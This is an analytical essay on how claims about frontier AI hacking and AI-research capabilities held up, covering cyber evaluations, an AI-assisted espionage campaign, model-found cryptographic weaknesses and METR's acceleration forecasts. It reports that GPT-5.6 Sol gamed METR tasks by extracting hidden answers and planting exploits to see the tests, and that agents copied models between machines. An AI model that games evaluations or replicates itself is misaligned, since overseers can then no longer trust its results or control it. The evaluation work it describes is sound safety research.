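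Irregular found GPT-5.1-Codex-Max similar to GPT-5 or slightly worse, whereas OpenAI found it much better than its predecessors. The difference is probably due to compaction, which lets the model condense its earlier work and continue past the limit on how much text it can read at once. OpenAI credited compaction with much of the improvement, but Irregular, which had access to it, did not have enough time to experiment with it properly. Irregular's conclusion therefore came from tests that did not draw out the model's full ability, the weakness in elicitation that Clymer and colleagues warned about.

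In the same card, OpenAI forecast that models would cross the High threshold "in the near future" but gave no date.

### The espionage campaign

Anthropic released *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) five days before OpenAI published its card. Anthropic had detected the campaign in September and attributed it to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while humans chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

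The campaign doesn't refute OpenAI's claim, which was about a different model. It is also hard to tell how strong the defences were. Government agencies and large companies seem likely to be well defended, but most of the attacks failed, and Anthropic did not name the organisations that the group breached. The attackers mostly used ready-made hacking tools, and people had to check Claude's results because it sometimes reported passwords that did not work. These facts are compatible with Irregular's view that models could not yet automate a whole operation against a reasonably hardened target.

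The campaign is a better argument against OpenAI's definition of the threshold. If a model does 80 to 90% of the work, the same team can attack many more organisations. That removes a bottleneck, even if the model never completes an operation alone or finds a new flaw. OpenAI's internal safety advisers seem to have had a similar worry. They agreed that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below High, but recommended that the company consider assessing routes to harm beyond the two in its framework.

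### Withdrawing the claim after 79 days

OpenAI repeated the claim and the forecast for its next programming model, GPT-5.2-Codex, which it described as very capable in cybersecurity but still below High. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) calls this a precaution. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but the model had passed all three tests, so OpenAI could no longer rule it out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less careful on social media, where he called the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

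The February card came 79 days after the November card. As with biology in 2025, the claim about the older model still stands, and OpenAI withdrew only the broader assurance about its best model.

GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as above the High threshold, scored only slightly better on one key test than GPT-5.2-Codex, the last model below it. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough. On CVE-Bench, which tested consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 tasks three times each, so the gap is about three runs out of 102, which could easily be chance. The gain on the simulated networks was larger. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. It also found two unintended shortcuts in OpenAI's test networks, which OpenAI then had to close.

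Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reported that GPT-5.3-Codex seemed materially similar to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex. GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage attacks, because it lost track between stages and failed to adapt when an early assumption proved wrong. Irregular described the High rating as a conservative way to deploy the model. On this evidence, OpenAI probably withdrew its claim before it became false, as Anthropic may have done with its claim about biological weapons in May 2025.

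### From High to Critical in 54 days

OpenAI's framework has one higher level, Critical. A model reaches it if it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human intervention. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, given only a general goal.

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI stated that GPT-5.6 Sol, its new flagship model, was below this level. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the model could find flaws and pieces of exploits but could not carry out autonomous attacks on hardened targets from start to finish. In tests on the web browsers Chromium and Firefox, it found bugs and some parts of an exploit but did not assemble a complete one. OpenAI added that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

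On 1 September, 54 days later, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold. In the tests described in its *Path to Astra* (2026), experts had the model attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

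In February, OpenAI could not rule out that its model was High, whereas in September it believed that Astra was Critical and described what the model had done. The July assurance about OpenAI's best model was therefore out of date, but the narrower claim about GPT-5.6 Sol was unaffected. That claim never implied that OpenAI's models at the time were harmless outside a laboratory, and in July, agents running a hacking test had compromised a third party's systems.

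The November 2025 claim would have lasted 287 days instead of 79 if it had ended only when OpenAI announced that a model could attack hardened systems. The longer figure is closer to how long the claim stayed true, but it is an upper limit, because OpenAI had been testing Astra for some time before 1 September and an earlier model may have met the lower High threshold without anyone demonstrating it.

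### What counts as a hardened target

Irregular reached a more cautious conclusion about the same model. Its FrontierCyber test has 226 challenges on real, current software and devices, with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws in widely used products. Irregular judged that attackers using Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

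Part of the disagreement may come from how hard each group pushed the model. In Irregular's version of the test, Astra attacked a browser component while one of the browser's main protections was off, so the exploit would not have been enough to take over an ordinary browser. In OpenAI's expert-led assessment, the model got past that kind of protection too. The two groups may also mean different things by "hardened". The definition of High qualifies the word with "reasonably", the definition of Critical uses it alone, and Irregular's verdict qualifies it with "fully", but there is no agreed scale for these levels. Whether a claim that a model cannot attack hardened targets seems to hold can therefore depend on who chooses the target.

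The difficulty ratings in FrontierCyber raise another problem. Irregular had sorted the challenges by how hard it expected them to be.

| Expected difficulty | Solved by GPT-5.6 Sol | Solved by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the easy, medium and hard challenges, and Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. Experts could evidently pick out the most difficult group, but below that their ratings were a poor guide to how well a model would do. This is a problem for the template by Goemans and colleagues, which assumes that a model that fails the easiest harmful scenario is unlikely to manage harder ones. GPT-5.6 Sol failed most of the easy challenges but solved a sixth of the hard ones, so the assumption needs checking for every new test.

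### The AI Security Institute's simulated networks

The most useful independent evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, which builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. A capture-the-flag exercise usually tests one skill, while a range requires the attacker to combine dozens of steps across several machines, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. An early mistake can make later steps impossible. The institute gives the model network access and no help, with a budget of up to 100 million tokens in the runs it reported in April 2026.

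| Network | What it simulates | First models to complete it | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network (32 steps) | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system (7 steps) | A later version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | A company network with stronger defences | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | 11 of 11 and 12 of 12 completed runs |

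The institute estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours. Models improved at it gradually at first. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o from August 2024 completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 completed 9.8, according to the institute's paper on its attack scenarios. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. It averaged 22 steps over ten attempts. It also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

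The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. The institute could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones, because the test network had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts.

Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower in those April tests. The institute warned against drawing strong conclusions from the failure, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and so the test did not measure its ability to attack industrial equipment. According to The Decoder, a later version became the first model to complete both networks. Tokenfeed reports that it succeeded on Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

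The April finding still stands if "Mythos Preview" means the exact weights that the institute tested that month. But Anthropic gave the later version to its partners under the same name. A customer who had read in April that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower would, after the update, have been using a model that could. Claims about models that developers keep updating need to identify the version.

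The later version also finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. With so few attempts, that difference could be due to chance. The success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement, because no earlier model had completed it.

### Zero Energy

After April, the institute started building harder networks. It spent five months designing, building and securing one called Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The institute had deliberately left a route through its earlier networks, but it left none in Zero Energy, so a model had to find a weakness the designers had not planted (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

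The two Astra models solved the range in every run that finished. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours and $429 of computation, while GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its networks before. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

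Twelve successes in 12 runs is strong evidence that the model can do the task reliably. If the runs were independent and the model's true success rate were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect record. The debate about whether occasional success means a model "can" do a task therefore hardly matters here. GPT-6 Astra's 11 out of 11 is slightly weaker evidence because it leaves out runs that did not finish.

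This does not prove that the models could break into any well-run company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up mistake gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The institute had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards, which matters for the risk from the public version but not for the claim that models could not do this. Open-weight models are some months behind, but their users can remove such safeguards.

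The head start is harder to assess. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the same network, so if it had the same head start, that was not enough to make the network easy. Its failure also supports OpenAI's July claim that the model could not attack hardened targets on its own, since the institute independently tested something close to that claim nearly five months later. The two later Astra models had no trouble with the task, and the institute judged that the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both.

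The institute had tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November and published the results on 1 December, so it knew the results for almost three weeks before the public did. This delay is fairly short by the standards of AI evaluation, but it is more than a third of the 54 days between OpenAI's July claim and its announcement about Astra.

### Avoiding detection

Much of what still holds from the old claims concerns defenders. None of the institute's published results shows a model beating a security team that is actively looking for it. Results from Irregular's shorter challenges suggest that this may reflect a limit in the models, not just a lack of testing. Irregular has reported average success rates for four OpenAI models on these challenges, which cover network attacks, finding and exploiting flaws, and avoiding detection.

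| Model | OpenAI's rating for hacking | Network attacks | Finding and exploiting flaws | Avoiding detection | Multi-stage scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Below High | 37% | 41% | 43% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | High, as a precaution | 86% | 72% | 53% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | 94% | 85% | 51% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | 100% | 100% | 52% | 59% |

The scores for network attacks and for exploiting flaws rose until the tests could no longer distinguish a better model from Astra, so those scores could not support any future claim that a model lacked these skills. The success rate on the multi-stage scenarios rose from zero to 59%, and Irregular reports that Astra completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once. The score for avoiding detection barely changed after February.

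Irregular did not use exactly the same challenges and set-up each time, so small differences between rows mean little. Compaction probably explains some of the jump between the first two rows, since Irregular used it fully only with GPT-5.3-Codex. But neither problem would easily explain why one column stayed so flat while the others rose steeply.

Models may find it hard to avoid detection because they often get no signal that somebody has noticed them. Naptime worked in 2024 partly because it gave the model immediate feedback. A model that sets off an alarm may get no feedback until a defender cuts off its access, which is too late to help.

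A success rate of about half still counts as ability, though, if the attacker has many possible targets. The defensible claim in December 2026 is that nobody has shown a model reliably taking over a well-defended network that a competent team is monitoring. The institute said in April that it planned to build networks with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, which would test the claim directly.

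### New weaknesses in cryptography

Most hacking exploits a mistake in a particular piece of software, which the developers can fix with an update. A mathematical weakness in a cryptographic algorithm is harder to deal with because it can affect every product that uses the algorithm, even those programmed correctly. Capture-the-flag tests include cryptography puzzles, but the puzzle designers build in a weakness and know the solution, so these tests cannot show whether a model could find a weakness that no expert knows about.

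On 28 July 2026, Anthropic published a result of that kind in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the result, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

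The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers usually count strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. Halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, would cut the work by far more than half, from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴.

No one was using HAWK yet, so the attack put no real messages or signatures at risk. But it disproved any claim that current models could not help find new cryptographic weaknesses. A claim that they could not find them alone could still be true, since a researcher took part and the result does not separate that person's contribution from the model's.

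The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reported that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies still brought forward their own move to those standards, to the first half of 2027.

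Because of the secrecy, outsiders cannot judge how severe the weaknesses are or how much the researchers guided the models. But Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms now in use, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The two companies also found weaknesses separately, which makes it less likely that either depended on one unusually lucky run.

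The assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 published in September 2026 was that the model showed no sign of developing novel offensive capabilities. Nothing published since has shown Opus 5.5 doing so. The joint statement came 74 days after the model's release on 22 September, but this is not another claim that failed within three months, because the assessment covered only Opus 5.5 and the December discoveries came from unreleased models.

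Mythos Preview's attack on HAWK had been public for eight weeks when the assessment was published, so the assessment was already wrong if read as a description of AI in general, or even of Anthropic's models.

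## 2025 to 2026: claims that models could not automate AI research

In November 2025, METR published a claim about AI research that, unlike OpenAI's claims about hacking, had an end date. METR judged that, if progress stayed on trend, the models OpenAI would develop over the next six months were unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times faster. It also thought they were unlikely to be able to acquire and defend the resources they would need to run independently of people.

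The first half of the claim is about a feedback loop in which AI helps researchers build better AI sooner, which then speeds up their work further. METR set the danger level at a speed-up of more than ten times, compared with researchers who have no AI help.

METR had made a similar claim about GPT-5 a few months earlier, without an end date. It covered "further incremental development", which METR defined as improvement no larger than the step from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. METR later accepted that a limit of this kind is circular. Such a limit also sets no date for retesting. For the next model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR limited its claim by date instead.

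### How METR arrived at a ceiling of 20 hours

METR wanted an upper bound on what OpenAI's models would be able to do by spring 2026, so it made cautious choices.

1. It started from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of two hours and 42 minutes, which had a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

2. It estimated how fast the horizons of OpenAI's models had grown in past years. There is only one history to estimate from, so METR used a bootstrap, a method that draws many new data sets at random from the original results and repeats the calculation on each. Every draw gave a slightly different growth rate and starting horizon.

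3. It moved the starting point back by 60 days, because OpenAI might have had a model this good in internal use before the release. This adds 60 days of growth to every projection.

4. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, the level that only one draw in 40 exceeded. For April 2026, this gave 13 hours and 25 minutes.

5. It set a ceiling of 20 hours, because it believed most other ways of extrapolating the trend would also stay below that. OpenAI had shared confidential information about the assumptions, and METR considered the ceiling justified in light of it.

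A rough calculation shows how much caution this added. METR's earlier research had found that horizons doubled every seven months over the long run and every four months more recently. Seven months of growth (five until April, plus the 60 days) would take a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes to about 5 hours 24 minutes on the slower trend and 9 hours 5 minutes on the faster one. METR's April figure is about one and a half times the faster-trend result, and the ceiling is more than twice that result.

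The bound applied only if the trend continued. METR could not rule out a breakthrough in algorithms or an unusually large increase in computation, and it had been making such forecasts for only about eight months. It also relied on assurances from OpenAI that it had not verified, including one that the company had shared every technique known to drastically improve the model's performance.

### From task length to research speed

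METR still had to explain why a model with a 20-hour horizon would not be dangerous. Its main argument was that the time spent checking AI-written code limits the speed-up. If reviewing and correcting the code takes a fraction *r* of the time needed to write it by hand, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/*r*, even if the AI writes instantly. METR thought *r* was probably above 10% in at least some areas, so a tenfold speed-up would require agents that hardly needed checking.

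Agents at the ceiling would still fail half the time on 20-hour tasks. METR expected the horizon for 80% reliability to be about a quarter as long, or about five hours.

METR also pointed out that agents had usually done worse in real settings than on its tests. Some that could solve hour-long programming problems had made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. In METR's own experiment in early 2025, experienced open-source developers got little or no benefit from AI, although models then had time horizons of about an hour. Independent replication would be harder still, since an agent would have to evade the police and fraud-prevention teams.

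The assumption that tests overstate real ability was the weakest part of this argument. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gives counterexamples in which AI agents wrote a web browser and a compiler, and converted a large game to run on a different system. These jobs would take people weeks or months, far longer than the agents' measured time horizons. Cotra, who works at METR, stressed that the jobs were extremely well specified. Most research isn't, so METR's assumption may still hold for research while failing for some kinds of software.

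### Whether the number held

METR posted its measurement of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November 2025, so the six months ended around 19 May 2026. The number can be checked against METR's measurements from that period.

On 20 February, METR published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The first figure for Opus 4.6's horizon was 14 hours and 30 minutes, above the bound for April. METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting on 3 March, and two days later Cotra gave the figure as about 12 hours, below the bound. GPT-5.3-Codex had a shorter horizon than Opus 4.6, so it was also below the bound.

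METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. This doesn't refute METR's forecast of at most 13 hours and 25 minutes by April, because METR had calculated the growth rate from OpenAI's models and set the bound for those models. But as a limit for the whole industry, the bound would probably have been wrong by March, a month before the date it applied to.

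The 2026 measurements are also not quite comparable to the forecast. METR still used the same method, but by then it had moved to a larger set of tasks that included more long ones.

The check is incomplete even for OpenAI. As of 8 May, METR had published no horizon for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released during the forecast period. The forecast was also meant to cover models in internal use. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, and the six-month forecast period included 10 May, 60 days earlier. If OpenAI was already using something close to that model in May, that model counts too. METR's standard method gave GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours, which is under the bound, but METR did not trust that figure.

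No published measurement using METR's standard method shows an OpenAI model exceeding the bound. But one correct forecast is weak evidence for the forecasting method, especially when its author gave it a 39 in 40 chance of being right.

### Whether the conclusion held

The conclusion matters more than the number, and it could have been right even if the number was wrong. As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, no model replicated itself independently. Agents in Palisade's May 2026 tests did copy models between machines, but the machines were undefended.

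For research speed, most of the evidence comes from outside OpenAI, and the figures measure quite different things.

| What people measured | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the value of their work, as technical workers estimated it | Around March 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Productivity of Anthropic's staff, as they estimated it | April 2026 | 4 times |
| Code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic, compared with 2024 | April to June 2026 | 8 times |
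| Speed at their own work, as Anthropic's staff estimated it | October 2026 | 12 times |

The first row comes from a survey of 349 people by METR (2026). METR warned that respondents have difficulty answering complex quantitative questions accurately. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raised similar doubts about the second row, and asked Anthropic to publish the question and say how long people had spent answering it.

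The figure for code is a count, so it doesn't depend on anyone's impression. But Anthropic called it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how eight times as much code would affect a researcher's total output. In every economic model that Kwa tried, coding agents alone more than doubled output if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Kwa presented this as a personal opinion that others at METR disagree with.

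All the figures from the forecast period are below ten, and Anthropic itself discounts the highest. There is no comparable public figure for OpenAI, but nothing suggests that its researchers were far ahead of Anthropic's. METR's conclusion about research speed very probably stayed true until it expired.

METR's conclusion might not have held for much longer. The 12 in the last row, from about five months after the forecast ended, is above METR's danger level. That figure comes from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Still, if METR had published its conclusion without an end date, people would now be arguing about whether it was false.

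### How the test stopped working

In November 2025, METR still believed its tasks could distinguish a much better model from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It checked this by constructing a hypothetical composite agent whose result on each task was the best any real agent had achieved. The composite had a time horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours and 35 minutes after METR removed seven questionable tasks. METR noted that this method picks out lucky runs, so no real agent was close to that level.

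The composite's score was still below the 20-hour ceiling. METR had very few tasks of 20 hours or more, and two of its five examples did not exist yet. It had no good evidence that its tests would show when a model reached the ceiling. It did try GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on two very long, hand-scored tasks, one of which was to write a program that tells users when and where to look at the stars. The model failed all five attempts at each task.

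By February, METR was running out of tasks hard enough to measure the best models. It estimated that 19 of its tasks would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least some of the time. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the upper bound was about 12 times the lower. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the ratio had been less than five.

Cotra's own forecast went out of date just as quickly. On 14 January, Cotra had guessed that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Fifty days later, Cotra called this much too conservative and expected more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. Cotra also wondered whether the idea of a horizon makes sense at that length. Unlike a one-hour repair, a month-long project can be split among a team, so agents that could reliably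 handle 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't fully work, because people on a large project rely on an understanding of the whole that nobody writes down.

In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but could not set one. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before in METR's tests. METR said it would need more hard tasks to set a bound by testing alone. It concluded that Mythos 5 was "likely unable to fully and reliably automate R&D" for frontier projects lasting several weeks, and that a more confident assessment would take more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

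METR had a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, because it detected more cheating than with any other public model in the same set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in another it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. The measured horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs with cheating.

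| How METR counted the cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving the runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

Counting a cheating run as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving such runs out removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which matter most. METR had faced the same choice with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but there it changed the result only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes.

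METR considered none of the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This argument is weaker than the one from November 2025, when METR measured a model to find out whether it was on trend. METR was now using the trend as part of its evidence about the model. Such reasoning is poorly suited to detecting a break in the trend, the one event that METR's forecast had explicitly excluded.

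By 20 November 2026, METR considered measurement a problem in itself. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also includes the words "are getting harder to measure", referring to the same capabilities.

### Scores, questionnaires and interviews

METR increasingly replaced its own tests with information from the developer. In September, METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 mainly from Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, its answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. METR also had ten working days to test the model on a few tasks of its own, and described these tests as a complement to the other evidence.

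In one of these tasks, Sunlight, an agent does open-ended research and writes a report. Another is a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Such tasks resemble AI research more closely than most software exercises do. But a handful of tasks is too few to estimate a time horizon, so METR could no longer state in hours how far a model was from the danger level.

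METR changed its question as well. In its evaluation of Opus 5.5, also from September, METR (2026) asked whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. Evaluators can answer the second question from records, without finding the model's limits, but only after the acceleration has begun. METR's 2025 test was supposed to give a warning before then.

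This kind of evidence also depends heavily on the developer. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries before METR approved the final text. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR takes no payment for its work but accepts access to the models and free use of them.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the model, but METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much about the risk. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration well before full automation, which was the subject of the dispute later in the year.

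### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's framework has a threshold for AI research, which METR describes as an early warning. When Anthropic applied it to Opus 5.5 on 22 September, it judged that the model was far from able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers, and that the company's internal measures did "not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration in the pace of development". Three weeks earlier, it had instead described Mythos 5.1's effect on research as "in line with current trends", which is reassuring only if the trend itself is not getting steeper.

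METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal records and interviewing about 15 employees. On 5 November, METR reported that most of the team had concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, they would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or near 3 times as fast.

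The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. In METR's main analysis, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). This interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions, such as different distributions of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

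The estimate dropped to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models in the index (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR's two possible explanations are that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

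Readers cannot fully check METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR also worked only from records and interviews, and had not asked to try the unreleased models itself.

### Whether the two statements conflict

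Anthropic's September statement and METR's November estimate do not contradict each other, because they measure different things. METR's figure of about two covers acceleration from every cause, while Anthropic's threshold counts only the part due to AI. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. One researcher at Anthropic thought that hiring, one of the other causes, was probably the biggest factor.

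If the overall pace is *g* times the old one and AI causes a share *s* of the increase, then AI alone would have produced a pace of 1 + *s*(*g* − 1). With METR's central figures, that is 1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1), or 1.8 times the old pace, which is just below Anthropic's threshold. At the same share, the overall pace would have to be 2.25 times the old one for AI alone to double it. That is well within METR's range, so METR's evidence doesn't show whether Anthropic was above or below the threshold.

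The two statements also differ on time. Anthropic requires the acceleration to be sustained, but its statement does not specify for how long. METR's data ran until late October and included newer, unreleased models, which made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump. Both statements could have been correct when they were made.

METR's baseline could also skew the comparison in either direction. Anthropic made rather slow progress for a while before late 2025, which may make the later increase look larger than it was. But Anthropic dates the first rise in its engineers' output to 2025, when Claude began to run code as well as suggest it, so the baseline already included some help from AI. A comparison with no AI at all would give a higher figure.

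METR's tenfold level from 2025 is yet another measure, because it concerns the speed of researchers and not the speed at which models improve. The two can differ enormously. Suppose that half the time on a project goes to waiting for training runs. If the staff do everything else 12 times as fast, the project finishes only about 1.8 times as fast. Staff at Anthropic could therefore be right that they work many times faster, even though the company's models improve only twice as fast. (One told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. Some of those experiments will lead nowhere.)

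In the public version of a report in August, Anthropic said that AI was not yet accelerating its research by a factor of two. This may have been accurate, but it gave a misleading idea of how far below two the estimate was. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

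The reading of 1.97 was 1.5% below the threshold of 2. The uncertainty in METR's estimate is tens of times larger than that margin, so the measure can't establish whether the company was above or below the threshold. Outsiders didn't learn how small the margin was until 5 November, 44 days after Anthropic published its statement about Opus 5.5.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) took a similar view of earlier models. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra went further, reading METR's report and Anthropic's framework as showing that the threshold "has already been crossed" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

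Anthropic disagreed, and in November it decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold. Mowshowitz objected strongly. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". I think that describes the evidence fairly. This uncertainty is also a reason not to make a release decision depend on whether the figure is 1.9 or 2.1.

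If models now improve twice as fast, a six-month forecast has to allow for as much progress as a one-year forecast once did. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

### Judgement

On 9 November, METR (2026) wrote that it believed Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to verify. It based this mainly on the model's performance in the training contest and on information from Anthropic. METR was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

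METR had written this view 47 days earlier, on 23 September, before it finished the study of acceleration, and it referred readers to that study for its broader understanding. The claim is also narrower than the one METR made in 2025. A company's research could speed up several times over before any model could do all of it, so a model that cannot fully automate research might still set off the feedback loop that worried METR.

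Judgement about which research is worth doing seems to be the main ability that models still lack. METR's published evidence for this comes from slightly older models. In spring 2026, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine learning project, according to a summary of the model's system card titled *METR*. Opus 4.6 had found two. METR estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to come up with, implement and test those insights. But Mythos Preview was poor at telling good ideas from bad ones, did not test its hypotheses enough and drew overconfident conclusions. In June, METR saw Mythos 5 choose the wrong measures of success and prioritise the wrong information in an open-ended research task.

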